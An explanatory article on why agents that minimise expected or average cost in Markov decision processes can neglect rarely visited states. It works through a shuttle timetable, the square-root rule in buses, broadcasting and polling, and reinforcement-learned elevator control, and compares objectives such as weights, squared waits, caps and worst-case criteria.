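# How minimising expected cost can make an agent neglect rarely visited states

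## How an expected-cost objective weighs states

Lift controllers, ambulance dispatch software and game-playing programs all have to choose an action, observe the result and choose again, thousands of times over. Their designers usually reduce performance to one number, the average cost the system incurs, and look for the decision rule that minimises it. Operations researchers have studied such problems since the middle of the twentieth century, and the same problems are studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Common situations make up most of the average and rare ones very little, so an agent can handle a rare situation badly and still achieve a low average cost. An agent neglects rare situations when its decisions or service there are markedly worse than it could provide. Whether this happens depends on what the cost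 includes and on how the agent arrived at its decision rule.

Suppose the owner of a delivery van checks the engine once a month, finds it good or worn, and either keeps it or replaces it. The engine's condition is the *state*, meaning everything about the situation that matters for the next decision. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "keep a good engine, replace a worn one". A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard model of sequential decisions. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a cost for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Much of the literature uses reward, which is cost with the sign reversed.

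Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, uses round numbers in an engine problem of this kind. Rawat uses rewards, but subtracting each reward from the highest monthly reward converts it to a cost without changing the ranking of policies. A month with a good engine then costs 0, a month with a worn engine costs 0.8, and a replacement costs 1.5. A good engine wears out in a given month with probability one half, and a worn engine stays worn until the owner replaces it.

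### From costs over time to visits per state

An objective combines the costs from each month into a single number. *Expected cost* is the cost of following a policy, averaged over chance. *Average cost* is expected cost per unit of time over an unlimited run. *Expected discounted cost* gives later costs less weight by multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 next month counts as 0.9 today, and the same cost a year ahead counts as about 0.28.

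Regrouping either total by state shows where the weight lies. At each step the agent is in exactly one state, so the bill for N steps equals the number of visits to each state times the cost of a visit, summed over the states. Divide by N, let N grow, and the visits become shares of time:

average cost = Σₛ d(s) · c(s)

Here c(s) is the expected cost of one step in state s under the policy, and d(s) is the *visitation frequency*, the share of time that the policy spends in s. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, write average reward in this form, as a long-run distribution over states multiplied by the mean reward in each. Discounting alters only how the visits count. A visit at step t has weight γᵗ, and a factor of 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one:

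d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the state at step t is s)

expected discounted cost = Σₛ d(s) · c(s) / (1 − γ)

Under the policy of keeping good engines and replacing worn ones, the van has a good engine two thirds of the time and a worn one a third of the time, so the average cost is 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5 a month. With γ = 0.9 and a good engine at the start, the discounted shares are 0.69 for good and 0.31 for worn, which gives the starting state slightly more weight, and the total discounted cost is 4.66.

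How often each state occurs depends on the policy as well as the world. Rawat also considers a cautious maintenance crew that replaces the engine at nine inspections in ten, whatever its condition. Under that policy, the engine is worn about 5% of the time instead of 33%. So a *rare state*, one with low visitation frequency, may be rare because the world seldom produces it or because the policy avoids it.

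A rare state can have very little effect on expected cost. Suppose that a state occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes (complete runs of a task), and that the agent takes a wrong action there which adds 10 units of cost. The mean cost per episode rises by 10/1,000, or 0.01. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 1,000 episodes has a standard error (its typical distance from the true mean) of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, which is three times the size of the effect. More than a third of such tests would not include the rare state at all. An engineer who compared the mean costs of a careful agent and a careless one would not see the difference, but might notice it by reading through the highest-cost episodes, since 10 extra units is ten standard deviations.

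### Why rarity alone does not produce neglect

It is tempting to conclude that any agent which minimises expected cost will be careless in rare states. For a finite MDP solved exactly for discounted cost, this is wrong. The reason lies in the equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Write V(s) for the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state s onwards. Then, for every state,

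V(s) = minimum over actions a of [ c(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. There is one such equation per state, and visitation frequency appears in none of them. Each compares the consequences of the available actions *given that the agent is already in s*. Nor do the states compete for good decisions. Because the next state depends only on the present state and action, choosing a better action in one state never obliges the agent to choose a worse one somewhere else. One policy can therefore achieve the minimum in all states at once, however rare some of them are, and Rawat, citing Martin Puterman's textbook, adds that this policy need not involve any randomness.

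In the original van problem, a good engine wears out with probability one half each month. Once the engine is worn, replacing it at once has an expected discounted cost of 5.69, against 5.92 for running it another month and replacing it then, a difference of 0.23. If the monthly probability of wearing out is instead 1 in 1,000, a worn engine turns up in about one month in a thousand, and the two costs are 1.51 and 2.16, a difference of 0.65. Replacing at once is more clearly the right action in this case because a new engine lasts longer. But for an owner who starts with a good engine, putting off every replacement by a month adds only about 0.006 to the expected discounted cost, compared with 0.56 in the original problem.

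Exact solution methods treat rare states no worse than common ones. Value iteration, the simplest of them, starts from a guess at V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of Bellman's equation to every state in turn, so a rare state gets as many updates as a common one. Each pass multiplies the largest error at any state by at most γ. In Rawat's engine problem, 59 passes at γ = 0.9 bring the estimates for both states to within 0.01 of their true values.

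Value iteration needs a separate entry for each state and known transition probabilities to give exact values, and neither is available in large problems. Rawat shows that the weights matter again once states have to share an entry. Suppose a single adjustable number θ must represent both values, as θ for a good engine and 2.1 × θ for a worn one. No choice of θ gets both right. For the costs above, a least-squares fit weighted by the maintenance crew's frequencies misses the true value of a good engine by 0.4 and that of a worn one by 3.3. With equal weights, the errors are 1.6 and 0.8. Rawat calculates that, under the crew's weighting, an error at the worn state must be about four times as large as one at the good state to count as much.

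How often a state or action occurs also matters when an agent learns from experience, because it affects how much evidence the agent gets. A learner trained only on the crew's records gets 86% of its (discounted) evidence from replacements of good engines, an action that the best policy never takes, and 4% from replacements of worn ones. Estimates based on so little evidence are noisy. If the records contained no examples of an action that the best policy needs, more records from the same crew would not provide any.

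### States that drop out of the score

Even an exact solution leaves two exceptions, and both concern states whose weight is zero rather than small.

In many applications the objective is to minimise expected cost from a given starting point, which is narrower than minimising it from every state. If a policy never reaches a state from that starting point, the state's visitation frequency is zero, and the action the policy prescribes there doesn't affect its score. For example, if a route planner sends every van around a flooded road, its instructions for a driver already on that road can be anything without changing the score. By Bellman's argument, there is a policy that is also optimal in the unvisited states, but its expected cost from the starting point is no lower. This becomes dangerous when a fault, or a change in the world that the model left out, puts the agent in an unvisited state.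 If a state has even a tiny positive visitation frequency, a worse action there raises expected discounted cost, so an exact minimiser will avoid that action.

Average cost is a further exception because it gives no weight to some states that the agent visits. In *Approximate discounting-free policy evaluation from transient and recurrent states*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2022) distinguish *recurrent* states, which an agent visits infinitely often in an unlimited run, from *transient* states, which it eventually leaves for good. If the van's owner never replaced an engine, the good state would be transient because the van would never return to it after leaving. A transient state has a long-run frequency of zero, so costs there don't affect the average, and a policy can be optimal for the average whether it takes good or bad actions there.

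An agent that maximises only its long-run average reward can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward along the way. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) constructs a case with three linked states and an exit. An agent that stays among the three states can receive at most 2/3 per step, while one that leaves eventually receives 1 per step for ever, so it should leave. From one of the states, two routes lead to the exit. The direct route loses K, which can be any positive number, while the longer route, through a neighbouring state, gains 2. The longer route therefore collects K + 2 more before the agent reaches its destination, but both routes have an average of exactly 1 because a one-off loss has no effect on an average over unlimited steps. A learning algorithm that aims only at the average may settle on either route. Yu and Heidt's basic algorithm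 has this defect, and they propose two further versions to repair it. In their experiments, both versions consistently did better on the way to the long run.

Stricter criteria count the missing costs. The *bias* of a policy from a given state is the expected sum, over the whole run, of each step's cost minus the long-run average, which is roughly what starting in that state adds to the total cost. *Bias optimality* asks for the lowest bias among the policies that already achieve the lowest average cost, and in Yu and Heidt's example it selects the longer, better route. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that every bias-optimal policy is also optimal for average cost, but the reverse need not hold.

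*Blackwell optimality* is stricter still. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it minimises expected discounted cost from every state for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has at least one such policy (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023, *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*). For any two policies and any starting state, the difference between their discounted costs is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it is either zero throughout or zero at only finitely many values of γ. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state. Their ranking from each starting state therefore stops changing past some value of γ below 1, and a policy that is best there remains best as γ approaches 1. Such a policy is also optimal for average cost, and it takes into account the costs incurred before the agent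 settles into its long-run behaviour.

These criteria are hard to use in practice. In 2023 Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of only two algorithms for computing Blackwell-optimal policies, both complicated, and of no public implementation of either. They proposed solving an ordinary discounted problem instead, with γ above a threshold that they show exists in every finite MDP. Blackwell optimality takes account of costs in transient states, but it leaves the designer's weighting of costs within each state unchanged, so it cannot correct a cost function that penalises a long wait too lightly.

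### Three causes of neglect

Real systems neglect rare states for three main reasons. The first is a *capacity trade-off*, where serving the rare case takes time or resources away from frequent ones. The second is *shared parameters*, where one model of limited size or memory must fit all states and the frequent states affect the fit most. The third is *missing data*, where the agent has too few examples of a rare state to learn what to do there.

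A capacity trade-off is distinctive because it can cause neglect without any mistake by the agent. A policy is "optimal in every state" if, from each state onwards, it makes the expected total cost, summed over everyone the system serves, as low as possible. The state includes which requests are waiting, so the policy is optimal even when a rare request is in the queue, and the best action then may be to serve somebody else. If that is the best action every time, the agent passes over the waiting request indefinitely, an extreme form of neglect called *starvation*. The policy is then optimal for its stated cost while a whole class of requests goes unserved. More data or a larger model would only help the agent find that policy sooner. Changing the outcome requires a different cost function, a limit on waiting that holds whatever the average, or more capacity.

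## A shuttle with one busy stop and one quiet stop

A single shuttle serving two stops gives a capacity trade-off simple enough to work out by hand. One rider arrives at stop A every minute, and one arrives at stop B every 100 minutes. Each visit to a stop takes 5 minutes and ends with the shuttle picking up everyone waiting there. The driver can't know who is waiting, so the operator can only choose a regular interval between visits to each stop. The operator wants to minimise total waiting, measured in rider-minutes (one rider waiting for one minute).

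### The square-root rule

If the shuttle calls at a stop every T minutes, the average rider arrives midway between two visits and waits T/2. A stop with r arrivals a minute therefore adds r × T/2 rider-minutes of waiting to each minute of operation. The operator's problem is to choose the two intervals that minimise

1 × T_A/2 + 0.01 × T_B/2, subject to 5/T_A + 5/T_B ≤ 1

The condition keeps the visits within the available time, since visits of 5 minutes every T minutes take up a share 5/T of it.

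If the operator adds a few visits at one stop and spaces them evenly, each extra visit saves about r × T²/2 rider-minutes, the derivative of the waiting cost with respect to visit frequency. In the best timetable this saving is the same at both stops. Otherwise the operator could reduce total waiting by moving a visit from one stop to the other. So 1 × T_A² = 0.01 × T_B², which makes B's interval √100 = 10 times as long as A's. With T_B = 10 × T_A, the time condition becomes 5.5/T_A = 1, so the shuttle should visit A every 5.5 minutes and B every 55. Visit frequency, 1/T, grows with the square root of demand.

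Riders at A wait 2.75 minutes on average and riders at B 27.5. The mean over all riders is (100 × 2.75 + 1 × 27.5)/101, or about 3.0 minutes. If the shuttle alternated between the stops, everyone would wait 5 minutes on average. If it visited them in proportion to demand, with a hundred visits to A for each visit to B, the overall mean would also be 5 minutes, but riders at B would wait more than four hours on average. The square-root rule gives a timetable between these two, with a shorter overall mean wait than either.

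Stop B has 1% as many riders as stop A but gets 10% as many visits, so it gets ten times as many visits per rider. B is still neglected, because its riders wait ten times as long as A's even though the shuttle could easily reach them sooner.

### The same rule in buses, broadcasts and queues

Researchers have derived versions of this rule for several kinds of service. *Dispatching Policies for a Transportation Route* examines when to dispatch a fixed number of vehicles along one route. If there are enough vehicles and each can hold everyone waiting, total waiting is lowest when the dispatch rate varies with the square root of the passenger arrival rate through the day. Quiet hours here correspond to the quiet stop in the shuttle example. Wilson (2006), in lecture notes on public transport, derives the rule by including a cost for each trip. If a trip costs C, a minute of waiting costs b and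 r riders arrive per minute, the best interval between trips is √(2C/(b × r)).

Real bus networks follow a similar pattern. Patwardhan, Erkol and colleagues analysed about 3,000 bus routes in 19 metropolitan areas and found that frequency grows as demand per unit of route duration raised to a power between 1/2 and 2/3. A route with 1% of the demand of another route of the same duration would then run 5% to 10% as often. They attribute the pattern to minimising total waiting on a fixed budget while accounting for crowding, though the fit does not prove that planners reason this way. Asplund (2021) compared versions of the rule with a fuller economic model of buses in Uppsala, Sweden. A version that included transfer time came close to the model's best frequencies, and Asplund considers it suitable for lines with 75 to 200 passengers an hour. Stop B, with 0.6 riders an hour, is far below that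 range.

In data broadcasting, a server transmits items one after another and each user waits for the item they need. One transmission satisfies everyone waiting for that item, just as one shuttle visit clears a stop. In *Scheduling Data Broadcast in Asymmetric Communication Environments*, Vaidya and Hameed show that the mean wait is lowest when the interval between transmissions of an item is proportional to √(l/p), where l is the item's length and p its share of requests. That minimum is half the square of the sum of √(p × l) over all items. For two items that each take 5 minutes to transmit, with request shares of 100/101 and 1/101, the formula gives 3.0 minutes, the same as for the shuttle.

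Vaidya and Hameed point out that this is a lower bound, because a real schedule can't always space every item evenly. The shuttle has the same problem. Ten visits to A and one to B fill 55 minutes, but the trip to B leaves a 10-minute gap at A, while the other nine gaps last 5 minutes. The mean wait at A is therefore 2.95 minutes instead of 2.75, and the overall mean is 3.2. A's riders wait a total of 50 rider-minutes in the 10-minute gap, compared with 25 over two 5-minute gaps, so each trip to B adds 25 rider-minutes of waiting at A. If C is 25 in Wilson's formula, the best interval for B is 71 minutes. The nearest workable timetable visits B every 70 minutes. Its overall mean is only 0.02 minutes lower than that of the 55-minute timetable, and riders at B wait 7.5 minutes longer on average.

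Queueing theorists study similar problems as *polling systems*, in which one server moves between several queues and loses time on each move. Customers also take time to serve, whereas riders board the shuttle instantly. In *Optimization of Polling Systems*, Boxma, Levy and Weststrate first let the server choose its next queue at random and look for the probabilities that minimise the work waiting in the system. If the server handles only the customers present when it arrives, each queue's probability should be proportional to the square root of its load, the share of the server's time that its customers need. If the server stays until the queue is empty, the probability should be proportional to the square root of load × (1 − load).

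They then used these frequencies as a guide to fixed schedules. In a test with loads of 0.878 and 0.05, the rule gave three visits to the busy queue for every two to the quiet one. Alternating visits were 1.3% better, while visits in proportion to load were about 47% worse. In another test, with three queues, the rule gave the best ratio of those they tried. The waiting work changed little near the optimum and rose sharply far from it, so a designer can often give a quiet queue somewhat more service without adding much waiting work.

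### From a long wait to no service

In the shuttle's cost function, every extra minute of waiting adds the same amount to the cost. The shuttle keeps returning to B because the cost of staying away grows without limit. Now suppose that a rider's recorded cost stops growing after K minutes, perhaps because the software closes unanswered requests at that point and records K as the wait, even though the riders are still waiting.

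A trip to B then reduces the booked cost only for people who arrived in the last K minutes, since everyone who has waited longer has already reached the maximum. On average, 0.01 × K riders arrived in that time. If B's interval is at least K minutes, collecting them saves an average of K/2 minutes each, or 0.005 × K² rider-minutes in total. When B gets almost no service and A has a visit every 5 minutes, giving up one visit to A adds 1 × 5²/2 = 12.5 rider-minutes of waiting, if the remaining visits are evenly spaced. The trip to B is therefore worth making only if 0.005 × K² is more than 12.5, which means K must be more than 50.

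For K up to 50 minutes, the best policy is never to visit B. Adding more trips to B would not help, because the first trips save the most and each further visit taken from A adds more waiting than the last. With K = 45, for example, abandoning B gives a booked cost of 2.95 rider-minutes per minute, compared with 3.02 for the 55-minute timetable. As K rises from 50 to 55, the best policy quickly restores service to B. The best interval between visits is 1/(0.2 − 10/K), which is 255 minutes at K = 51, 130 at K = 52 and 67.5 at K = 54. At K = 55 it reaches 55 minutes, and raising the limit further changes nothing because no rider waits that long.

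More generally, abandoning B is optimal when K is at most the length of a visit times the square root of the demand ratio, here 5 × 10 = 50 minutes. Halving the length of a visit would lower this threshold to 25 minutes. It would also halve both intervals, so B's would still be ten times A's. The evenly spaced timetable is an idealisation. On a real timetable, a trip to B adds 25 rider-minutes of waiting at A instead of 12.5, which raises the threshold to about 71 minutes. When K passes that threshold, the best policy changes directly from no service at B to a visit about every 70 minutes, with no gradual return.

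A similar result holds for web crawlers, programs that keep local copies of web pages and must choose which ones to fetch again. Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, maximise the share of requests that receive an up-to-date copy. Each request served a stale copy counts as the same loss, whether the page changed an hour ago or a week ago. They prove that when the crawler fetches pages at random times, the best policy is never to refetch a page whose ratio of requests to changes is below a threshold.

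With the shuttle's numbers, a crawler makes one fetch every 5 minutes on average and keeps copies of two pages, one requested every minute and the other every 100 minutes. Under Azar and colleagues' formula, it should never fetch the second page again if both pages change more often than about once every 45 minutes. Azar and colleagues also quote an account of earlier work on pages of equal importance, which contrasts this objective with keeping the average age of copies low. To keep average age low, a crawler should visit a page more often if it changes more often, though less than proportionally. The two objectives can therefore require opposite treatment of a page that changes very often.

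### When calls are visible

The fixed timetable wastes many trips. The shuttle visits B every 55 minutes and collects an average of 0.55 riders per visit. If riders arrive independently, nobody is waiting on 58% of visits. Suppose riders at B can now press a call button. The waiting riders are then part of the state, and the agent can decide how to respond to each call.

If the cost of waiting rises by one unit a minute with no upper limit, the shuttle should set off for B as soon as it finishes its current visit. The trip adds 25 rider-minutes of waiting at A, whether the shuttle goes now or later. Holding the trip for a second caller would make the first wait another 100 minutes on average, and could save only those 25 rider-minutes. When the shuttle leaves promptly, callers at B wait between 5 and 10 minutes. The mean wait is about 2.75 minutes at A and about 2.8 overall, so both stops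 do at least as well as in the ideal timetable. In this example, better information removes most of the neglect without any change in the cost function.

The result depends on the shuttle having to serve each caller eventually. If the operator can refuse calls, whether the shuttle serves a lone caller at B depends on the cost assigned to a refusal. A trip for one person adds 25 rider-minutes at A and at least another 5 for the caller's own wait. With the same arrival rates and travel times, the policy that minimises expected cost refuses every lone caller at B if a refusal counts as 20 rider-minutes, and none if it counts as 60.

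The operator may even give refusals no cost by accident. This happens if the operator measures the mean wait of only the riders the shuttle carried, which leaves out refused callers. The shuttle would then get its best possible score, 2.5 minutes, by serving only A.

### Weights, squared waits, caps and worst cases

A designer who finds 27.5 minutes too long can change the objective in several ways. The table compares them on the original problem with no call button, assuming evenly spaced visits. All times are in minutes. The last column shows B's interval if its demand falls to one rider in 1,000 minutes.

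| Objective | Mean wait at A | Mean wait at B | Overall mean | B's interval | B's interval at a tenth of the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 2.75 | 27.5 | 3.0 | 55 | 163 |
| Mean wait, with B's riders counted four times | 3.0 | 15 | 3.12 | 30 | 84 |
| Mean squared wait | 3.0 | 14.1 | 3.15 | 28 | 55 |
| Mean wait, with B's interval at most 20 | 3.3 | 10 | 3.4 | 20 | 20 |
| Longest wait | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

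Weighting also works through the square root. Vaidya and Hameed suggest multiplying an item's demand by its priority, so a weight of 4 doubles B's visits relative to A's. This almost halves the wait at B and adds 4% to the overall mean wait. The agent may still abandon B, though. If the recorded cost of a wait is capped at K minutes, a weight of 4 only lowers the threshold for K from 50 minutes to 25.

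Squaring each wait gives long waits disproportionate influence, so one wait of 30 minutes counts as much as a hundred waits of 3 minutes. With visits every T minutes, the mean squared wait is T²/3. Repeating the earlier derivation gives visit frequencies proportional to the cube root of demand, which makes B's interval 4.6 times A's. This is close to the result with a fixed weight of 4, but the two objectives differ more when demand changes. If demand at B falls to a tenth, B's interval grows to 55 minutes with squared waits and to 84 with the fixed weight. Researchers have used squared waits as the training cost for lift controllers.

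Jiang and Vaidya, in *Response Time in Data Broadcast Systems*, tested several such rules in simulations with 250 items and a million requests per run. Whenever the server was free, it sent the item with the highest value of (time since last broadcast)^α × demand/length. Setting α = 2 is meant to minimise the mean wait, and α = 3 corresponds to the cube-root rule. Raising α from 2 to 3 increased the mean wait and reduced the variance. This trade-off was most favourable when demand was moderately uneven, with about half of all requests going to the 33 most popular items. When demand was nearly equal, α made little difference. When the top 33 items drew 91% of requests, raising α reduced the variance but greatly increased the mean.

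Jiang and Vaidya found that under the rule for the lowest mean, the variance first rose as demand became more uneven and then fell, because by then hardly anyone was requesting the unpopular items. Variance over requests, like the mean, weights each item by its demand, so a low variance doesn't show that people who want a rare item are getting it promptly.

A cap on B's interval is a **constraint**, and it gives the same guarantee whatever the demand. In this example it raises the overall mean wait by about 13%, more than the weight or the squared waits do. At a 20-minute interval, the last rider-minute saved at B adds 11 rider-minutes at A, so the cap has the same effect as a weight of 11 on B. Transport planners routinely use such limits. For example, MIT (2017) lecture slides on setting bus frequencies allocate a fixed fleet between routes to maximise passenger benefit, subject to a maximum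 interval on each route. Constrained MDPs apply the same idea to sequential decisions by minimising one cost while keeping others below set limits. If the available vehicles cannot meet all the limits, the problem has no solution, whereas a weight always produces some timetable.

The differences are somewhat larger on timetables that one vehicle can run. The overall mean is 3.2 minutes when B's interval is 55 minutes, 3.4 when it is 30 and 3.8 when it is 20. Equal service still gives a mean of 5 minutes, because alternating visits are already evenly spaced.

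Minimising the longest wait gives B the most protection and has the highest overall mean. *Persistent Monitoring in Discrete Environments* (Alamdari, Fata and Smith, 2012) studies this objective for a robot that must keep returning to a set of places, for instance to look for algae blooms. Each place's longest gap between visits is multiplied by a weight for its importance, and the robot's route should make the largest result as small as possible. With equal weights and direct travel between any two places, the best route is the shortest tour that visits each place once before starting again. For the shuttle, this means alternating between A and B.

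With unequal weights, a worst-case objective may protect a quiet place less than an average does. Alamdari and colleagues want visits in proportion to importance, not to its square root. If the shuttle's operator used the arrival rates as weights, visiting A every 5.05 minutes and B every 505 would make the two costs equal. This is the proportional timetable again, and it is far worse for B than the one that minimises the mean wait. The protection in the last row of the table comes from treating a minute at B as equal to a minute at A, regardless of how many people are waiting.

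Visiting every place equally often can also be a poor choice when the weights do reflect importance. Alamdari and colleagues construct a case with one central place of weight 1 and several outlying places of weight 1/n, where n is the total number of places. For n = 7, a tour that visits every place once per round has a cost of 12. Returning to the centre after each outlying place reduces the cost to 2. The best route is hard to find in general, because its length before it repeats can be exponential in the number of places. Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer approximate methods, which they tested on problems with thousands of places and on a crime patrol of San Francisco.

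The longest wait is also an awkward objective for an agent that learns by trial and error, because a maximum depends on the whole history, whereas an average or discounted cost is a sum over steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Weighted Latency for Multi-Robot Persistent Monitoring*, observe that most learned patrol methods use a substitute, such as the current time since the last visit, and so may not find the best policy for the worst case. They add the worst delay so far and the elapsed time to the state, which lets them express the worst long-run delay as an average cost and apply standard reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the resulting policies had lower worst-case delays than representative alternatives.

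### Whether the neglect is a mistake

Given the stated cost, the 55-minute interval is the right answer. Compared with equal service, it shortens the wait by 2.25 minutes for each rider at A and lengthens it by 22.5 minutes for each rider at B. Over 100 minutes, that saves 225 rider-minutes and adds 22.5. Anyone who objects to the timetable must therefore reject something in the cost function. Someone who thinks the thirtieth minute of a wait is worse than the third could square the waits. Someone who thinks the people at B have fewer alternatives could give their waits more weight, and someone who thinks nobody should have to wait an hour could set a maximum wait. Boxma and colleagues likewise treat the choice of weights as a way to represent costs or to balance efficiency and fairness.

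The case for minimising the mean wait is stronger when the same people use both stops in proportion to overall demand, because each person's average wait then falls from 5 minutes to 3. Jiang and Vaidya make this point about broadcasting, where the lowest mean is best for a "virtual" user whose requests match the overall pattern. Someone who always boards at stop B gets the 27.5-minute wait and doesn't benefit from the shorter wait at A. An operator can accept that result, but the overall mean of 3.0 minutes doesn't describe that rider's experience.

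Neglect is a specification error when the written cost is lower than the loss the designer cares about. The limit at K minutes is one such error if a rider's loss keeps growing after the software stops counting it. Discounting can have a similar effect. Suppose that calls are visible and the agent discounts costs by 5% a minute. Leaving one rider waiting for ever then has a total cost of 1/0.05 = 20 rider-minutes, while fetching that rider at once costs about 22 (17.5 for the riders at A and 4.5 for the caller's own wait). The best policy therefore leaves a lone caller at B until at least one more person calls, on average 100 minutes later. A designer may have chosen the discount factor only to make a learning algorithm stable, without meaning to judge how long a rider should wait.

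The cost function leaves out some harms, such as a missed hospital appointment or a rider who gives up on the shuttle. Riders who give up also distort the demand figures. If half of B's riders give up because of the wait and the operator recalculates the timetable from the lower demand, B's interval rises from 55 minutes to 76. The new timetable is optimal only for the riders who remain, because the calculation no longer includes those who left.

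## Elevators trained on squared waiting times

Controlling a building's elevators is like the shuttle's problem with more vehicles and more stops, and in the 1990s nobody knew the best policy for it. In 1995 Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn a policy by trial and error in a simulated building with 10 floors and 4 cars. The buttons and car positions alone gave about 10²² states, far too many for value iteration. The agents trained only on the states that came up in simulation, so they got little practice in states that rarely came up.

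Each car had its own agent, which used *Q-learning*. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the expected discounted cost of each action in each state. After a decision, it moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the cost that followed plus the discounted lowest Q in the next state. A small neural network stored the estimates. In one version the four agents shared a network, and in the decentralised version each had its own. Every agent received the same cost signal, based on waiting throughout the building. Training covered 60,000 simulated hours, almost seven years, and took four days on a workstation of the time.

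The traffic was an afternoon rush hour, with an average of 84 riders an hour travelling to the lobby from each of the nine upper floors. The building therefore had no quiet stop like B, and the rare event was a long wait instead.

### Why squaring favours the rider who has waited longest

Crites and Barto list four possible objectives: the average wait, the average combined wait and travel time, the share of riders who wait more than about 60 seconds, and the sum of squared waits. They chose squared waits to keep waiting times low while encouraging fair service.

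Crites and Barto (1998), in *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents*, illustrate the choice of squared waiting times with two riders. Waits of 2 and 8 seconds have the same mean as waits of 4 and 6, but their mean squares are 34 and 26. One more second adds 2w + 1 to the squared wait of someone who has already waited w seconds, so it adds 11 after 5 seconds and 101 after 50. If a car must delay one of two riders, and the delay would be equal for either, a squared cost favours collecting the one who has waited longer, while the plain mean gives no reason to prefer either.

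The training signal grows faster than the square of the wait. At each moment, the cost rate is the sum of the squared waits so far of everyone still waiting. Without discounting, a rider who waits W seconds therefore adds W³/3 to the total. The waits of 2 and 8 seconds then cost 1.9 times as much as those of 4 and 6, compared with 1.3 times for squared waits. A cost rate proportional to each rider's wait so far would make the total proportional to the squared waits.

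A steep signal also counteracts a danger of discounting. Crites and Barto multiply a cost t seconds ahead by e^(−0.01t), so a cost 100 seconds ahead counts for 37% of its size. If each second of waiting cost 1 unit, never picking up a rider would have a discounted cost of 100, however long that rider had already waited. Starvation could then be optimal, as it was for the shuttle with discounted costs. Under their squared signal, never picking up a rider costs 2 million units if the rider has just arrived and 17 million after a five-minute wait. This cost keeps growing as the rider waits, so it eventually exceeds any fixed cost of making the trip.

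### Rules the agents could not break

The agents did not control everything the cars did. A car could not pass a floor where a rider wanted to get off, and it could not turn round until it had served every rider travelling in its present direction. Crites and Barto included these two constraints because passengers expect them. They added three more from their own knowledge of the problem:

- A car could stop only where someone wanted to get on or off.
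- It could not stop to collect riders at a floor where another car had already stopped.
- Given a choice between going up and going down, it went up, because rush-hour traffic tends to draw cars to the bottom of the building.

This left each agent to decide only whether to stop at the next floor or continue past it. The rules guaranteed that a rider inside a car would reach the right floor, but they didn't limit how often cars could pass someone waiting in a hall, so only the cost function discouraged this.

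### Results in the rush hour

Crites and Barto compared the learned controllers with several hand-written ones over 30 simulated hours. The sector rule, similar to those in many real buildings, gives each car a zone. "Longest queue first" sends upward-moving cars to the queue whose first rider has waited longest. ESA searches for the fastest way to deliver everyone now in the system, and FIM searches for assignments that keep squared waits low. The table gives the mean wait in seconds and the share of riders who waited more than 60 seconds, first with downward traffic only and then with two amounts of upward traffic from the lobby.

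| Controller | Mean, down only | Over 60 s | Mean, 2 riders up a minute | Over 60 s | Mean, 4 riders up a minute | Over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector rule | 21.4 | 1.12% | 27.3 | 9.24% | 30.3 | 13.50% |
| Longest queue first | 19.1 | 0.89% | 21.9 | 2.87% | 23.5 | 4.92% |
| ESA | 15.1 | 0.25% | 18.0 | 1.56% | 20.1 | 3.12% |
| FIM | 16.0 | 0.11% | 17.9 | 0.50% | 20.8 | 3.10% |
| Learned, shared network | 14.8 | 0.09% | 16.9 | 1.53% | 18.6 | 2.49% |
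| Learned, decentralised | 14.7 | 0.07% | 16.9 | 1.40% | 18.8 | 2.40% |

With downward traffic only, riders waited an average of 14.7 seconds under the decentralised agents and 21.4 seconds under the sector rule. The share who waited more than a minute was 0.07% under the agents and 1.12% under the sector rule. About 23,000 riders used the elevators in 30 hours at these arrival rates, so roughly 16 people waited that long under the agents and 250 under the sector rule. The figure for FIM was about 25, and the difference of nine people between FIM and the agents could easily be due to chance.

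"Longest queue first", which gives priority to the longest wait, left more than ten times as many riders waiting over a minute as the decentralised agents did. This is presumably because passing nearer calls to reach the oldest one delays everybody else.

Longer training reduced long waits far more than it reduced the mean. Crites and Barto repeated the experiment with shorter runs, in which the agents reduced their random exploration more quickly. After 950 hours, the mean wait was 19.3 seconds, already better than under the sector rule, but 1.69% of riders waited more than a minute, a larger share than under that rule. Compared with this run, the full 60,000 hours of training reduced the mean by about a quarter and the share of long waits by 96%. These are single runs, so the figures are noisy. But all the agents had the same cost function, so the extra long waits after brief training came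 from poor learning rather than the objective. Crites and Barto also advise training on heavier traffic than the system will face, because it gives agents more experience of long queues, where good decisions matter most.

### Upward traffic that was absent from training

The agents had trained only on the downward rush. Crites and Barto then added two riders a minute travelling up from the lobby, about one in seven of all riders. The agents still had a shorter mean wait than FIM, 16.9 seconds compared with 17.9. But over the whole test they left roughly 370 to 400 people waiting more than a minute, about three times the 130 under FIM.

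This difference does not show up in the mean squared wait, which was 476 for both FIM and the agents with the shared network. A mean square is the square of the mean plus the variance, which comes to 320 + 156 for FIM and 286 + 190 for the agents. The agents' shorter mean wait offset their larger variance. A designer who specifically wants to prevent waits of over a minute would have to include that threshold in the objective or set it as a constraint.

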